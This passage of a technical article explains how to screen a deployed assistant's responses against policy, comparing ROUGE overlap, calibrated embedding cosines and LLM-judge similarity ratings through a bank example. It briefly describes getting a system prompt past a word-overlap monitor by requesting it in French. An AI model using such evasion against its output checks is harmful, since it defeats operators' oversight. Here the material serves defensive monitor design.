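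The references therefore don't need to be close in wording, but they do seem to need to cover the same subject. Each reference answers the same request as the harmful responses. In roughly three-quarters of cases, all three unsafe answers to other requests scored below every harmful response to the original request. The bank's pension advice would similarly tend to score low if the bank's references covered only shares.

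A bank doesn't know in advance what its customers will ask, so it can't write a reference for each request. Using full sample answers as references instead of single sentences should reduce false alarms on short refusals, but the bank would need many such answers. It would also need one threshold for all requests. *HarmMetric Eval* only ranks responses to the same request, so a method could do well on it even if harmful responses to one request scored 20 and safe responses to another scored 40.

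Yang and colleagues also found a way to use ROUGE without a reference at screening time. They fine-tuned a small LLM as a classifier on 300 examples, 200 labeled using ROUGE-1 scores and 100 labeled by people. It scored 0.90 overall, higher than any existing method. On a separate set of responses, it agreed with human labels 82.9% of the time, about as often as an existing classifier built for that set (82.5%).

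### Leaks, paraphrases and translations

Shared wording is the right signal when the policy protects the wording itself. If a response contains a 15-word sentence from the system prompt, the longest run of shared words is at least 15, however long the response or the prompt is. Extra text therefore doesn't dilute the match as it does with an embedding. The operator can also see which words caused the flag, which makes false alarms easier to fix. Some false alarms will come from sentences in the system prompt that the assistant is supposed to repeat, such as a standard greeting, and the operator should leave those out of the protected text.

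When a policy bans a kind of content, such as investment advice, a score that counts shared words will miss most rewordings, though it will catch careless repetitions. Translation is the extreme case. "Vous devriez placer vos économies dans les actions de cette société" gives the same advice as the bank's English reference but shares no words with it, so its ROUGE score is 0. An attacker can also get protected text past such a score by asking for the system prompt in French. The bank could store a French translation of the prompt, but the model may word its own translation differently, and a check for long runs of shared words could then miss the leak.

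## Cosine scores from text embeddings

Counting shared words gives the French translation of the bank's reference text a score of 0. A multilingual encoder can give it a higher score because embeddings depend on what words mean, not only on which words are used. But the cosine score is harder to interpret, because the meaning of a value such as 0.80 depends on the encoder, while a ROUGE-1 recall of 80 has a fixed meaning.

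### From text to score

To score a response, a program first splits it into tokens, and the encoder assigns a vector to each token. These vectors depend on context, so "shares" gets different vectors in "this company's shares" and "shares a joint account".

The program then pools the token vectors into one vector for the whole text. Many encoders average them, while others keep only the vector of a special marker added at the start of the text. An encoder built from an LLM may keep only the last token's vector, which is the default in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024). LLMs usually process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

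The bank has to pool the way the encoder's developers did. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) computed both the average and the start marker's vector for 1,000 English sentences with four language models. With two of the models, DeBERTa and Electra, the two vectors for the same sentence were almost perpendicular, with a cosine near 0. Yet both worked about equally well for predicting grammatical and other linguistic properties, so they seem to hold much of the same information in different forms. These were general language models not trained to compare sentences, so the result is only weak evidence of how well cosine works with encoders made for that purpose. Still, the result shows that a response pooled one way and a reference text pooled another way can get a meaningless score.

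Next, the program normalises each vector by dividing it by its length, so that every vector has length 1. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Normalising them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is also 0.96. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the cosine unchanged, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

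It is easy to skip the normalisation by mistake. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) notes that OpenAI's and Google's embedding services returned normalised vectors in April 2025 but that many other encoders did not. A program that takes the plain dot product of unnormalised vectors would get 24 in this example instead of 0.96. Some software reports distance instead of cosine. This is harmless because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is always 2(1 − cosine), which is 0.08 here.

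ATYUN's *e5 base v2* reproduces sample code for the encoder E5. The code averages each text's token vectors, normalises the averages, takes their dot product and multiplies it by 100. It also cuts every text after 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words, so any investment advice the bank's assistant gave after that point would not affect the score.

### Why each encoder has its own band

If embeddings were spread evenly across all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0. With 768 numbers per vector, a common size, the typical deviation from 0 would be about 1/√768, or 0.04. Vectors from real encoders cluster in a small part of the space, so even unrelated texts can score high.

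Encoder training helps explain this. In contrastive training, developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022), which introduced E5, used pairs from across the web. Training then raises each text's cosine with its partner relative to its cosines with the other texts in the same batch.

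The usual training loss, InfoNCE, divides every cosine by a temperature, τ. Suppose a text's cosine with its partner is higher by a gap g than its cosine with each of n other texts. The loss is then log(1 + n·e^(−g/τ)), a formula that *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives for a special case. For a given n, the loss depends only on g/τ. With 1,000 other texts and a gap of 0.2, the loss is about 3 at a temperature of 0.05, so training continues to widen the gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 0.000002, so further training barely changes the gap. At 0.05, the gap would have to be 1.0 for the loss to be that low.

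A low temperature therefore lets an encoder finish training with scores that differ very little. It doesn't determine whether those scores are high or low, since cosines of 0.95 and 0.75 give the same loss as 0.2 and 0. But developers often start from a language model such as BERT, whose vectors are already crowded into a narrow cone, as You describes. Training at a low temperature probably leaves much of that crowding in place.

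Hugging Face's *multilingual e5 base*, which documents an E5 encoder, attributes the encoder's cosine score range of about 0.7 to 1.0 to its training temperature of 0.01. Hugging Face's *bge base en* reports a range of about 0.6 to 1 for an early BGE encoder trained at the same temperature, and recommends version 1.5 to reduce this clustering of scores at the high end.

The difference is easy to see with single words. karmiq, in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion with an E5 developer, compared "cat" with other words using two encoders:

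| Pair | Multilingual E5 | Multilingual MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| cat, mouse | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| cat, house | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| cat, clock | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The two encoders ranked the pairs in the same order. The developer replied that E5 used a temperature of 0.01, while encoders like the second one default to 0.05, and that the lower temperature had improved ranking in preliminary experiments. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) tested much higher temperatures, but also found that its encoders ranked search results less well as the temperature rose, in this case from 0.1 to 0.7. Search only needs the right order, so its developers have little reason to avoid a narrow band of scores.

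A bank setting a threshold has to account for the band the scores fall in. Multiplying a cosine by 100 doesn't turn it into a percentage. With this E5 encoder, a threshold of 70 would flag almost everything the assistant wrote, including the opening hours. Rounding scores to whole numbers would discard useful detail, since the scores for "house" and "clock" are only about one point apart.

karmiq tried stretching the scores so that the lowest in the list became 0 and the highest became 1. That works for a slide in a talk, but not for screening, because a response's score would then depend on which other responses happened to be in the list.

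### Six encoders on the same sentence pairs

Tacheny measured how much these bands differ, using 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark and dividing the human ratings by 5 to scale them from 0 to 1. In this table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that an encoder ordered the pairs exactly as people did. The average error is the average difference between the mean cosine and the mean human rating across ten score ranges, weighted by the number of pairs in each range.

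| Encoder | Rank correlation | Average error | Pairs scoring 0.8 or more | Precision at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 0.042 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 0.087 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 0.084 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 0.220 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 0.354 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 0.359 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoders order the pairs about equally well, but the same cosine corresponds to very different human ratings with different encoders. Among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was between 0.699 and 0.763 for the first three encoders, 0.633 for bge-base, and only about 0.2 for the last two, including the 0.189 mentioned earlier. The bge-base encoder is version 1.5, so the newer version hasn't removed the problem.

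Precision here is the share of pairs scoring at least 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8. People rated 24.5% of all pairs that high, so accepting every pair would give a precision of 24.5%. At the same threshold, e5-base and gte-base have only slightly higher precision than that. The table also implies that they accept nearly all of the similar pairs, while all-mpnet accepts only about half. If a bank replaced all-mpnet with gte-base and kept its threshold at 80, its check would no longer miss many similar pairs, but it would flag nearly every pair, including dissimilar ones.

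Of the six encoders, e5-base has the highest rank correlation and all-mpnet has the lowest, although all-mpnet's values look more sensible. For screening, an encoder that scores violations above ordinary responses within a narrow band is better than one that spreads scores over the whole scale but ranks them less accurately.

### Turning cosines into human ratings

Tacheny's remedy is to calibrate the scores by fitting a function that converts each encoder's cosines into estimates of the human rating. The function never decreases as the cosine rises, so it can't reverse the order of two pairs. Tacheny fitted three kinds of function on 5,749 other pairs from the same benchmark, each time minimising the squared difference between the estimate and the human rating.

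The simplest is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. For a cosine s,

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

The number a determines how steeply the curve rises, and −b/a is the cosine at which it reaches 0.5. Suppose an encoder has a = 20 and b = −17. A cosine of 0.80 gives as + b = −1 and a calibrated score of 0.27, while a cosine of 0.90 gives +1 and a score of 0.73. A difference of 0.10 in cosine therefore becomes a difference of 0.46 in calibrated score. A cosine of 0.70, which looks fairly high, becomes 0.05.

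The sigmoid can't reach the top of the scale, however. A cosine is never more than 1, and with these numbers g(1) is 0.95, so even an exact copy of the reference text would score only 0.95. In Tacheny's test, no sigmoid-calibrated score reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted no pairs.

Beta calibration avoids this limit by using three numbers instead of two. It first converts the cosine to u = (s + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and then calculates

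g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + a ln u − b ln(1 − u))))

with a and b above 0. As the cosine approaches 1, the term −b ln(1 − u) grows without limit and the calibrated score approaches 1. The curve can also rise at different rates near the top and the bottom.

Isotonic regression fits the best series of steps that never goes down. Suppose four pairs have cosines of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and people rated them 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. The second and third ratings are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.3, and the calibrated scores become 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The fit can follow any rising pattern, but it creates ties and needs more rated pairs than the other two methods.

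All three worked about equally well on the 1,379 test pairs. The average error fell to between 0.013 and 0.039 for every encoder. At a calibrated threshold of 0.8, precision was between 78.9% and 85.9%, compared with 29.0% to 73.4% for raw cosines. The average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. Some difference remained because any two encoders disagreed in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases about which of two pairs was more similar.

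Calibration improved precision for e5-base mostly by moving a badly placed threshold. In the sigmoid example, a calibrated score of 0.80 corresponds to a raw cosine of about 0.92, so thresholds set at these equivalent scores flag the same responses. A bank that uses labelled responses to choose a raw threshold for its own encoder won't catch any more violations by calibrating first.

Calibration is still useful if staff need to read the scores, or if the bank expects to change encoders and wants its threshold to keep roughly the same meaning. Tacheny advises checking after each change that the threshold has kept that meaning.

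### When the ratings come from somewhere else

Tacheny also applied the fitted functions, unchanged, to two datasets in which people had judged how related pairs of sentences were. SICK-R has 9,927 pairs rated from 1 to 5. Tacheny used 5,231 pairs from STR-2022, a dataset by Abdalla and colleagues whose scores come from people repeatedly choosing the most and least related pairs.

The calibrated scores were too low on both SICK-R and STR-2022, with average errors of 0.064 to 0.111 and 0.079 to 0.140 respectively, several times the error on the original benchmark. Calibration increased the error for the three encoders whose raw cosines were already close to human ratings. For example, the sigmoid raised all-mpnet's error on STR-2022 from 0.046 to 0.140. Calibration still reduced the error for the encoders with the narrowest bands of raw cosines, and gte-base's error fell from 0.357 to 0.083.

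The most likely reason is that people asked about relatedness rather than similarity would give higher ratings in the middle of the scale. The calibrated scores came close to the human ratings near 0.8, where sentences are both similar and related. But the datasets also contain different sentences, and the study can't separate the two effects. The encoders' scores stayed comparable with one another on both datasets because they were all too low in much the same way.

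A bank that wants calibrated scores should therefore fit the calibration function to its own responses, using similarity ratings from staff who know whether the policy covers a subject or a specific recommendation. The benchmark is a poor substitute because only 15 of the 2,758 texts in Tacheny's main test had more than one sentence. In addition, none of the six encoders is built from an LLM. A calibrated score of 80 would still estimate a similarity rating, not the probability that the response breaks the rule.

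A threshold may also need to change with the kind of text, even when the encoder stays the same. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used the encoder SONAR to check text against two collections. The threshold they chose corresponds to a cosine of 0.80 for LLM answers about US federal regulations and 0.58 for passages from novels and other books. The tasks also differed, so the gap doesn't come from the subject alone.

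### Are cosines arbitrary?

A better-known criticism of cosine similarity is that its values can be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for a type of linear model used to recommend films or products. The model represents each user and each item as a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

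Rescaling vectors can change the cosine between items without changing the model's predictions. Suppose a user has the vector (2, 3) and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions, which are the dot products of the user's vector with each item's vector, are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the user's second number by 10 and dividing each item's second number by 10 gives (2, 30) for the user and (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) for the items. The predictions are still 5 and −1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98.

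The penalty that developers add to keep the numbers small determines whether training rules out such rescaling. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, rescaling doesn't affect it, so every rescaled version is an equally good solution. In one case, Steck and colleagues could choose a solution in which any two different items had a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

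Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep models, which include text encoders, but they don't prove it. Their result may not apply directly to encoders trained with a contrastive loss, for two reasons. Training computes that loss from the cosines themselves, so a rescaling that changed the cosines would usually change the loss too. A typical similarity encoder also processes both texts in the same way, so nothing can stretch the response's vector while shrinking the reference text's. They suggest training on cosine similarity as a remedy.

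*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that training removes the freedom to rescale if it keeps every item's vector at length 1. The proof overlooks some special cases. For example, the items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can become (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). These still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. With thousands of varied texts, a rescaling that keeps every length at 1 is very unlikely to exist, so the conclusion should hold in practice. Bouhsine also points out that normalising afterwards doesn't repair vectors trained on plain dot products. A bank should therefore prefer an encoder trained with cosine.

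A cosine of 0.8 does not mean the same thing for every embedding model. Although e5-base was trained on cosine similarity, it still gives a score of 0.8 to barely related sentences.

### What "not" does to a cosine

The bank's refusal is a harder problem than the band because the encoder may rank it incorrectly. Kersting and colleagues give an example with SONAR, using a long sentence about research grants that begins by saying "additional funding may be available". Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be" gave 0.98, even though this reverses the meaning.

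Calibrating the scores with an increasing function can't fix this, because 0.98 still maps to a score at least as high as 0.96 does. Any threshold that flags the harmless rewording therefore also flags the negation.

This is a single pair of sentences, and Cao's figures suggest that close paraphrases more often outscore negations. But Kersting and colleagues also ran a larger test in which an LLM rewrote passages of US regulations, either keeping their meaning or changing it, sometimes to the opposite. Of the changed passages that each method classified, a plain cosine comparison caught 75%, and the researchers' own method, which measures how the embedding changes from one sentence to the next, caught 99%. Both methods could leave about half of the passages undecided. Kersting and colleagues attribute the plain comparison's misses to cosine's weakness with negation. *Benchmarking Large Language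 Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) gives an example with an LLM's response. With the encoder GTE-large, a reference answer had its highest cosine with the LLM's conclusion and its second highest with its own negation.

An embedding may still contain the information that a sentence is negated, even if the negation barely changes the cosine score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) compared embeddings of phrases with and without "not" in encoders that handle both images and text. Adding "not" moved the vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. If both vectors have length 1, a move of 0.31 gives a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95, which is only about 0.05 below the score for identical vectors.

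If text-only encoders work the same way, a small classifier trained on the embeddings of real advice and real refusals could learn the direction that cosine mostly ignores. The bank would need labelled examples of both, but it could keep its encoder. It could instead train the encoder further, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* does with contrasting sentences written by an LLM. The new encoder's scores may fall in a different band, so the bank would have to choose its threshold again. The bank could also send only the flagged responses to an LLM judge, but it would have to test how the judge handles negation too.

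## Asking an LLM to rate similarity from 0 to 100

The bank can send its refusal and the reference text to an LLM judge, with instructions to rate their similarity from 0 to 100. The judge compares the texts directly, without turning either into a vector, and can take account of a "not" that barely changes the cosine similarity. But the score depends on which LLM the bank uses and how it words the instructions, and a second call with the same texts may return a different score.

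### What the prompt contains

A rating prompt usually contains the two texts, a definition of similarity, a description of what different scores mean, and an instruction to reply with a number. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, used a prompt of this kind to study how LLM judges rate pairs of documents. It defines similarity by the underlying ideas, "rather than surface-level lexical features, word choice, or syntax", and divides the scale into four bands:

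| Score | What the band stands for, in short |
|---|---|
| 76–100 | Identical or nearly identical meaning |
| 51–75 | More alike than different, but subject or ideas differ in ways that matter |
| 26–50 | Some overlap, but the differences outweigh it |
| 0–25 | Different subjects and ideas |

With the bank, the two documents would be a reference text and a response. If the judge rates each pair separately, comparing every sentence of a ten-sentence response with four reference texts takes 40 calls. A judge is therefore more practical for whole responses, or for the few already flagged by a score that takes less compute.

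The definition of similarity can also skew ratings. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to consider four factors when rating sentence pairs, including sentence structure and shared vocabulary. Those two factors give a judge a reason to rate the bank's refusal high. Aksoy and colleagues tell the judge to disregard shared wording, which suits the bank better.

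### A shared topic or the same meaning

The rating depends on the bands as much as on the definition. The full wording of all four bands in the table mentions subject matter, and the refusal has the same subject as the reference text, so a judge could reasonably rate the refusal between 51 and 75.

Aksoy and colleagues also tried a rubric based on the six levels of the STS Benchmark, spread over 0 to 100. Under this rubric, two texts on the same topic that are not equivalent should score between 17 and 33. With a threshold of 50, the refusal would probably cause a false alarm under the first rubric and pass under the second.

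The researchers measured the effect with one judge, Google's Gemma 4, on pairs of documents that were identical except for one negated sentence:

| Prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Definition without bands | 91 |
| Definition with four bands | 81 |
| STS levels | 64 |

The judge and the documents stayed the same, so the 27-point range comes from the description of the scale (and some random variation). The STS levels suit the bank's ban on recommendations, while the four bands would suit a ban on the whole subject. The bank has to choose its threshold again whenever it edits the rubric.

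### What one altered sentence does to a rating

The main experiment in *Semantic Needles* tested seven judges: GPT-4o, three variants of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4. The researchers altered a sentence from the middle of a Wikipedia article by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article.

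They then put up to nine sentences before the altered sentence and up to nine after it, which gives 100 combinations of length and position. The surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from a random one. The judge compared this text with the same text containing the original sentence. Seven judges, three alterations, two kinds of context and 100 combinations make 4,200 settings, and the researchers ran at least 100 documents in each.

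Every judge penalised negation most, a changed name or date less, and a swapped "and" or "or" least. The size of the penalties varied widely. This table shows three of the judges, with the last two columns for altered sentences in their original context:

| Judge | Average rating of a single sentence against its negation | Gap between an "and"/"or" swap and a negation | Largest extra penalty for an early change |
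|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 37 points | 5.3 points |
| Gemma 4 | 18 | 15 points | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 5 to 6 points | About 1 point or less |

The other four judges' averages in the first column lie between 18 and 52, much lower than the cosines near 1 that encoders often give a sentence and its negation. This is encouraging for the bank, but the researchers always negated a sentence by inserting "not", so they can't tell whether the low scores reflect the new meaning or a tendency to treat any added "not" as a major change. The difference matters for a response such as "Do not leave your savings in the bank, put them in this company's shares", which contains a "not" and is still advice. The bank's refusal also differs from the negated sentences they tested, because it repeats the whole reference sentence after "I can't tell you whether".

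The last column compares changes in the first half of a text with changes in the second half. The extra penalty for early changes was small for most judges, and for the others it varied with the test conditions. When the altered sentence was surrounded by unrelated ones, GPT-4o penalised late changes more than early ones for two of the three alterations. Removing the bands from Gemma's prompt cut its extra penalty for early negations from 6.0 points to 0.9.

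Ratings rose with the length of the documents, since longer pairs have more text in common. A judge that rated only the share of unchanged sentences would give 90 to a pair of ten-sentence documents that differ in one sentence. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini gave average ratings above this share at every length in the original context, while GPT-4o's average was below it at nearly every length. When one sentence was negated in documents of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 99% of pairs at 90 or above, and GPT-4o rated 16% that high. A company that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol and kept a threshold of 90 would go from flagging few of these pairs to flagging nearly all of them.

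Aksoy and colleagues measured how ratings respond to changes, not whether the ratings are correct, so their results don't show that either judge is wrong. A rating of 95 is sensible for a program that looks for near-duplicates, but it would be a bad rating for two sets of medical instructions that differ on whether to take a drug.

Context also affected the ratings. Surrounding the altered sentence with sentences from an unrelated article, rather than its original neighbours, raised the average rating in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. The researchers favour the explanation that only the original neighbours can contradict the altered sentence, which makes the change look more serious. Ratings for negation, the alteration most likely to cause a contradiction, rose the most with unrelated context.

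The length results don't apply directly to the bank's check, because the added sentences in the experiment appeared in both documents. The bank compares a one-sentence reference text with a response that may be ten sentences long, and extra sentences in only one text could easily lower the rating. The experiment is closer to comparing a response with a whole system prompt. For that comparison, the GPT-5.6 Sol result suggests that a response leaking the prompt with one instruction reversed would still score very high.

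### Ratings that pile up on a few values

LLM judges may use only a few of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Aksoy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o's scores were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, the values on either side of the boundaries between bands. When scores cluster at these boundaries, they hide small differences between responses, and many different thresholds flag almost the same responses.

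Replacing the original context with unrelated sentences raised GPT-4o's mid-range scores for negated sentences from about 50 to about 75.

With the STS rubric, Gemma gave nearly half of the negated pairs a score of 66, the highest in the level for texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. It put 75% of the "and"/"or" pairs in the top level, most often with a score of 98. Aksoy and colleagues had expected few pairs there, because that level is for texts that mean the same thing.

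Removing the bands might not spread the ratings evenly. It raised Gemma's ratings and cut the gap between the mildest and the most serious alteration from 15 points to 7. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes similar crowding when judges rate the quality of a single response. On a scale of 1 to 10, the better responses often got more than 8 and the worse ones only slightly less, with many ties. Rating quality is a different task from rating similarity, but the result makes it unlikely that band edges are the only cause of the crowding.

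Calibration made cosines from different encoders comparable, and it could do the same for ratings from different LLM judges. However, it can't distinguish between two responses that received the same rating from the same judge.

### Comparing a text with itself

A text compared with an identical copy should score 100, so the bank can easily test a new prompt by using it to compare identical texts. In *Semantic Needles*, Gemma passed this test more than 99% of the time with each of the three prompts that asked for a rating.

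A fourth prompt, meant to make the score more objective, failed badly. It asked Gemma to list the facts in each document as triples of subject, relation and object. A program then divided the number of shared triples by the total number of distinct triples and multiplied by 100. Identical documents averaged 58 and scored below 50 more than a third of the time.

Identical texts scored below 100 because Gemma listed the same facts differently on different calls. One sentence said that a half-built sloop was christened Stork on a given date. The triple containing the date had "the half-built sloop" as its subject on one call and "Stork" on the other. The program required an exact match, so the sentence scored 33 against itself. Two lists of two triples would produce that score if they shared one of their three distinct triples. Longer texts gave more chances for such mismatches, and the average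 score for identical texts fell from 71 for texts of up to three sentences to 53 for texts of 14 or more.

The scores were so noisy that an altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time. A score with no information about the alteration would have done so 50% of the time. Looser matching or less random output might help, but a fixed formula doesn't make a score reliable when an LLM supplies its inputs.

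### Agreement with human ratings

Other studies do test similarity ratings, by comparing them with people's. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, had three open-weight LLMs rate sentence and text pairs from nine English similarity datasets, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.83 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.81 for Qwen3 32B and 0.80 for gpt-oss-20b.

On the STS Benchmark, the three judges reached correlations of 0.85 to 0.87, hardly better than the 0.81 to 0.86 of the encoders in Tacheny's test. Newer or larger judges may do better, but a bank shouldn't assume that an LLM orders pairs more accurately than an encoder that costs far less to run. The judge also can't be too small. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters did almost as well as with 27 billion (0.83), but the correlation fell to 0.73 with 4 billion and 0.33 with 1 billion.

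The judges also agreed less with people on longer texts. The average correlation was about 0.83 for texts of fewer than five words and 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more, which include most chatbot responses. The datasets behind these averages differ in subject as well as length, so length may not explain the whole drop.

Li and colleagues tested whether the range of the scale affects agreement. Six LLM judges and twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, chatbot answers and summaries. For the main comparison, the researchers averaged the judges' ratings of each item and compared the result with the students' average.

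Their measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 only if the two sets of ratings are identical. An ordinary correlation ignores a constant difference between them. If people rate four pairs 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a judge rates them 40, 60, 80 and 100, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the intraclass correlation is 0.77. Lowering the score for a constant difference is useful for screening, because a judge that rates everything 20 points too high would cause false alarms at a threshold set from human ratings.

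| Scale | Agreement on all items | Average difference, as a share of the scale | Agreement on the STS Benchmark | Average difference on the STS Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.878 | 11.4% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.928 | 8.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that LLM judges agree best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Agreement was only 0.013 higher than on the 0 to 100 scale, and not every judge did better on 0 to 5. Mistral 7B agreed better with people on the 0 to 100 scale, and Llama 3.3 did equally well on both. The 0 to 100 scale also produced the highest agreement on the STS Benchmark, the only one of the six benchmarks about similarity.

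The scale also had little effect on how each judge rated sentence similarity. After the researchers converted each judge's ratings to a common range, agreement across the three scales on the STS Benchmark was 0.955 for Llama and 0.922 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.868 and 0.680 on chatbot answers. A judge that gives a pair 4 out of 5 on one scale and about 80 out of 100 on another will be about equally accurate on both. So the overall advantage of the 0 to 5 scale comes from the other tasks and doesn't show much about similarity ratings. The 0 to 100 scale's lead on the STS Benchmark isn't strong evidence either, because it rests on 25 pairs and the students' ratings also varied with the scale.

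The average difference of 8.7 points is between the average score from six judges and the average from twelve people. A single judge would probably be further off, so 8.7 points probably understates the error in a check that uses one judge and a threshold of 70 or 80.

### Fewer levels

The obvious response to clustering is to give the judge fewer values to choose from. Li and colleagues' result is sometimes relevant to this idea but doesn't test it, because their judges could give fractional scores on every scale. A judge that can answer 3.7 out of 5 has at least as many values to choose from as one limited to whole numbers from 0 to 50.

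*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how LLMs use stored memories of a user, compares rating scales with different numbers of levels. Three judges rated 30 samples for problems such as flattery, using rubrics of five to ten points. They agreed exactly on 40% of samples with the five-point rubric and 13% with the ten-point rubric.

Most of that gain may come from rounding, though. If one judge would give 7 out of 10 and another 8, a coarser scale can make their scores match without bringing their opinions any closer. The developers also measured the gap between the judges' scores as a fraction of the scale's length, and it fell only from 0.088 to 0.073. With 30 samples, that difference could be due to chance.

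Fewer levels are still worth trying because people can write a clear description for each of five levels and check whether the judge follows it, which they can't do for 101. But with only five levels, the bank has very few places to put its threshold.

### Averaging repeated ratings

In part of their experiment, Aksoy and colleagues sent each judge the same single-sentence pairs twice. Depending on the judge, the two ratings were identical for 19% to 70% of pairs and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average.

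If the bank uses the least stable of these judges and its ratings of a given response follow a normal distribution, an average difference of 10.8 between two ratings implies a standard deviation of about 9.6. With a threshold of 70, a response whose long-run average is 68 would reach the threshold on 42% of single calls. Averaging four calls halves the standard deviation, but the response would still reach the threshold 34% of the time. A response with a long-run average of 50 would reach it on about 2% of single calls and almost never on an average of four. Averaging therefore removes most of the rare, large errors but reduces errors near the threshold much less. The real benefit may differ because clustered ratings don't follow a normal distribution.

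Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found variation of a similar size when two small OpenAI models rated the quality of responses from 1 to 10. Each response was rated 50 times, and the margin of error for a single rating was about 1.2 points either way, equivalent to 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Yagubyan attributes 45% of the total variation in scores to this noise. That share would probably be lower in screening, because the responses in the test were all good, with averages above 9, so they differed little in quality.

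A cheaper way to make ratings more consistent is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM picks its words, to 0. Yagubyan tested this with LLM judges choosing between two responses. At the default temperature, about 14% of a judge's choices differed from its majority choice. At 0, the share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A repeatable answer may also be repeatedly wrong. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, asked three judges whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. This table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of consistent and inconsistent summaries that a judge labelled correctly:

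| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning sampling off didn't make judges more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it made them less accurate, but the drops are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Taking the majority answer from three runs gained 1.2 to 2.5 points at three times the cost. Choosing the best judge instead of the worst gained about 20 points, which suggests that a bank should compare judges before it pays for repeated calls.

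Averaging can't correct an error that a judge makes every time. If GPT-4o penalises early changes more than late ones, the average of 50 ratings will have the same bias. Averaging does help with the clustering of scores, since a response that scores 50 on some calls and 75 on others gets an average between the two.

### A yes/no question about the policy

The bank wants to know whether a response gives investment advice, and similarity to a reference text is only a rough guide to that. It can instead ask an LLM judge directly, "Does this response recommend an investment decision to the customer?" The correct answer is yes for the paraphrase and no for the refusal, however many words each shares with the reference text. The question also covers advice to move a pension, which would otherwise need its own reference text.

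Asking about harm instead of similarity seems to help with refusals. In Yang and colleagues' test, two LLM judges that rated harm were better than cosine similarity at ranking harmful responses above refusals. However, those judges gave ratings rather than yes/no answers.

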